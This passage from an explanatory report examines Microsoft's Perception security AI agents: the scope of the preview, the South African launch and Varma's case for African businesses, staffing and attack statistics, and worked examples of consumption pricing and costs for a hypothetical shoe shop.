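The November phrase is probably the most accurate. CRN and Forrester wrote before the preview opened. Gadget's *Project Perception links cyber agents* (2026), published two weeks after it opened, called the preview public, as did United Nations University. But none of this shows that Microsoft accepted every customer who asked.

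A preview can be announced publicly and still be limited in the number of customers, the countries or the features it covers. Microsoft held back one feature, repairs without human approval, but has not publicly explained what else "limited" covered.

The only documented conditions for joining the preview are using Defender and accepting consumption pricing. CRN mentions no minimum company size, application process or list of eligible countries. If Microsoft chose the participants, they may have had unusually complete Defender installations, and the agents may do worse at an ordinary company than the preview's results suggest.

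Since 17 November, customers have been able to buy the released agents without joining a preview.

### The announcement in South Africa

South Africa was part of the worldwide preview and had no separate release. Tredger's article, published on 30 July by the Johannesburg news site ITWeb, gives the same date as everywhere else, 3 August, though the phrase "public preview in SA in August" in its summary could suggest a separate release. Gallot's launch post, which another South African site, IT-Online, republished the day before ITWeb's article appeared, describes a single preview for customers worldwide.

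Microsoft adapted its sales argument to the region through Kerissa Varma, its chief security advisor for Africa. Tredger and Gadget quote her in identical words, so the quotes evidently come from a Microsoft press statement. The two articles are good evidence of what Microsoft announced, but they don't independently confirm that the product suits South African companies.

Perception has no documented South African users. Microsoft's two published customer cases are from the German company TÜV SÜD and the American company Insight Enterprises. Microsoft also has no documented commitment to store Perception's data in South Africa, and no documented local price or contract terms. Gadget links to a South African edition of Microsoft's product page, which shows that Microsoft was marketing the system there but not where it processes the data.

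A South African hospital, for example, would need to ask where the agents store and process data before switching them on. The agents read sign-in records and emails, and their sessions record what they find. The hospital may face legal limits on sending such information abroad, and the agents may process it in a different place from where the hospital keeps its ordinary Microsoft files.

### Varma's case for African businesses

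Varma argues that African businesses need protection "around the clock" because AI makes smaller targets worth attacking. Microsoft says this change matters most for organizations with few security resources or less mature defenses. It also says that specialists are scarce, especially outside business hours.

This argument is strongest on staffing. A company with two IT employees can't watch alerts all night, whether or not its attackers use AI. An agent that sorts alerts overnight would give such a company monitoring it doesn't have now.

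Such a company may still have nobody to approve the agents' recommendations before morning. Microsoft partly acknowledges that the agents need people, telling Tredger's readers that the technology needs support from staff training, security processes and "organisational readiness". Businesses with the least security expertise are likely to find those hardest to provide.

Tredger's article gives two South African figures alongside this argument, one on attacks and one on staff.

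Check Point, which sells security products, reports that South African organizations each faced an average of 2,065 attacks a week in June 2026, or about one every five minutes. The figure presumably includes failed attempts.

If an analyst spent five minutes on each attempt, the work would take 172 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. But many attempts are things like junk emails and password guesses, which ordinary software can often block without anyone looking at them. So a company can't use the figure to work out how many alerts its staff, or Perception's agents, would have to examine.

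It also provides little evidence for Varma's claim about smaller businesses, because it is an average for one month and doesn't separate small businesses from large ones. Check Point did record more attacks in Angola and Kenya than in South Africa, which has a much larger economy than either. This fits the claim, since attackers evidently don't concentrate only on the largest markets. But without figures from earlier years, we can't tell whether this is new or related to AI.

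**63% of roles.** Microsoft cites a 2024 survey by the CSIR, South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, which found that 63% of cybersecurity roles in the country were partly or wholly unfilled. This sounds as if almost two thirds of the jobs were vacant, but the word "partly" makes a big difference. Take an imaginary company with three kinds of security role:

| Role | Positions | Filled | Partly or wholly unfilled? |
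| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Engineer | 2 | 2 | No |
| Manager | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Two of the three roles (67%) count as partly or wholly unfilled, but only two of the eight positions (25%) are vacant. The shortage could therefore be much smaller than the survey's headline figure suggests. The survey is also two years older than the product.

Even so, it supports Microsoft's case better than the attack count does, because Microsoft is selling a way to do more security work with fewer people. How much Perception would help a company depends on which staff it lacks. The released agents mostly do analysts' work, so they wouldn't solve the main problem of a company that has enough analysts but can't find an engineer to install updates.

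### How Microsoft charges

During the preview, Microsoft measured usage in Security Compute Units (SCUs), units of the computing capacity that its security AI uses. CRN reported that the agents use SCUs at different rates, depending partly on how intensive the task is. Sorting a routine alert should therefore cost less than reconstructing a break-in.

On its current product page, Microsoft still describes the pricing as consumption-based but doesn't mention SCUs or give a unit price. Customers can pay in two ways:

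- **Pay-as-you-go** requires no commitment.
- **An AI Flex Plan** commits the customer for one or three years, with payment monthly or up front. The customer can spend the commitment on several Microsoft AI services, including Perception, Security Copilot and GitHub Copilot, and move spending between them.

The Flex Plan reduces the risk of committing to too much Perception. If the shoe shop expected to use $1,000 of it a month and used only $600, its developers could spend the other $400 on GitHub Copilot. But three years is still a long commitment to a product that has been on general sale for less than a month, and Microsoft's page doesn't advertise a specific discount for it.

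Some large customers have already committed to spending a certain amount on Azure, and Perception counts toward that commitment under either option. If a company is struggling to use up its commitment, the agents may cost it almost nothing extra. A small business is less likely to have such a contract, so the agents would probably be an added expense.

Microsoft provides a cost estimator, but it requires administrator access, so a company comparing Perception with a rival's product can't simply look up the price and work out the bill.

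### What Security Copilot's prices suggest

Microsoft prices its older product, Security Copilot, by the Security Compute Unit (SCU). Licensing School's *Overage in Security Copilot* lists the price as $4 an hour for each SCU a customer reserves in advance and $6 an hour for each SCU of overage, meaning use beyond the reserved amount.

A customer must reserve at least one SCU, according to Microsoft's Security Copilot page, and in 2024 Microsoft suggested starting with three. An average month has 730 hours, so the bills for keeping reserved units on all month would be:

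| Reserved units | Calculation | Monthly bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 × $4 × 730 | $2,920 |
| 3 | 3 × $4 × 730 | $8,760 |
| 32 | 32 × $4 × 730 | $93,440 |

The last row matches a warning in Lundy's *Microsoft Copilot Cyber updates will be costly*, written during Perception's preview. Microsoft's calculator estimated that 50 Security Copilot users would need 32 SCUs an hour, which Lundy priced at $93,440 a month. That is the cost of running all 32 units day and night. Paying for them only during 176 working hours a month would cost $22,528.

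Reserved capacity has surprised at least one customer. Thomas (2025), in *Microsoft Security Copilot Pricing*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, complained that the setup page gave the hourly price without making clear that the charge would run 24 hours a day, even when no agents were working. One complaint doesn't show that this is common, but the mistake is easy to make because $4 an hour sounds cheap, though it adds up to $2,920 a month.

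None of these bills is a price for Perception, so buyers shouldn't treat $93,440 as its cost for 50 people. Lundy's warning is still a good reason to get an estimate before buying. "Consumption-based" suggests that Perception's customers pay for the work the agents do and not for idle hours, which could make a large difference to the bill.

### A monthly bill for the shoe shop

Suppose the shoe shop's 1,000 alerts arrive in one month. The Triage Agent handles 800 of them, catching eight attacks and raising 40 false alarms, and the Attack Investigation Agent then examines all 48. Assume Perception costs $4 per SCU, as Security Copilot does, with no charge for idle time. The number of SCUs per task is invented, since Microsoft doesn't publish it:

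| Task | Times a month | SCUs each | Total SCUs | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage an alert | 800 | 0.1 | 80 | $320 |
| Investigate a real attack | 8 | 3 | 24 | $96 |
| Investigate a false alarm | 40 | 3 | 120 | $480 |
| **Total** | | | **224** | **$896** |

At these rates, the shop would pay less than a third of the $2,920 that one reserved unit costs. More than half of its bill would come from investigating false alarms. Under consumption pricing, the Triage Agent's accuracy affects the customer's bill as well as its security, because the customer pays for investigations that the agent's mistakes set off.

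The total depends heavily on the invented rates. If triage took 0.5 SCUs per alert instead of 0.1, it would cost $1,600 and the total bill would rise to $2,176. A company can replace these guesses with real numbers by running the agents for a few weeks and checking Microsoft's usage dashboard in the Defender portal, which breaks spending down by agent, playbook and user.

### Could a smaller company afford it?

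Many small businesses could afford $896 a month, but whether it is worth paying depends on local wages. Reading the 800 alerts by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 67 hours, so the shop would pay roughly $13 for each hour of reading it avoids. That would save a lot if an analyst costs $60 an hour but very little if an analyst costs $15, especially after counting the time someone spends checking the agents' work.

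Perception could be a worse deal in South Africa than in the United States if Microsoft charges the same dollar price in both countries. A weaker rand would also raise the local cost of a contract priced in dollars. On its Brazilian price page for Security Copilot, Microsoft warns that the price in local currency is only a reference and that the final amount depends on exchange rates and tax. South African buyers should ask which currency their contract uses.

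However, comparing the bill with an analyst's wages makes sense only if the company could hire an analyst. The CSIR survey suggests that some South African companies can't. Their realistic alternative may be to leave most of the alerts unread, so Perception could be worth the money even where wages are low.

Customers with Microsoft 365 E5, a premium business subscription, get Security Copilot at no added cost up to a monthly limit, which Lundy puts at 400 SCUs for every 1,000 licenses. A company with 50 licenses would get 20 SCUs, worth $80 at the regular price. A company with 1,000 licenses would use up its allowance in twelve and a half hours at 32 SCUs an hour, the rate in Lundy's example. Microsoft prices Perception separately, so the allowance may not cover it.

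Microsoft advises new customers to begin with narrow, low-risk tasks, which also helps control the cost. The shoe shop could start on pay-as-you-go pricing, with agents triaging only alerts about its database and administrator accounts, and add other tasks once it knows what each one costs.

It could also set a monthly budget, which Microsoft's tools allow, but it should find out what happens when it reaches the limit. If the agents keep working, a flood of alerts could produce a very large bill. If they stop, an attacker could use up the budget near the end of the month by setting off thousands of harmless alerts, and then break in.
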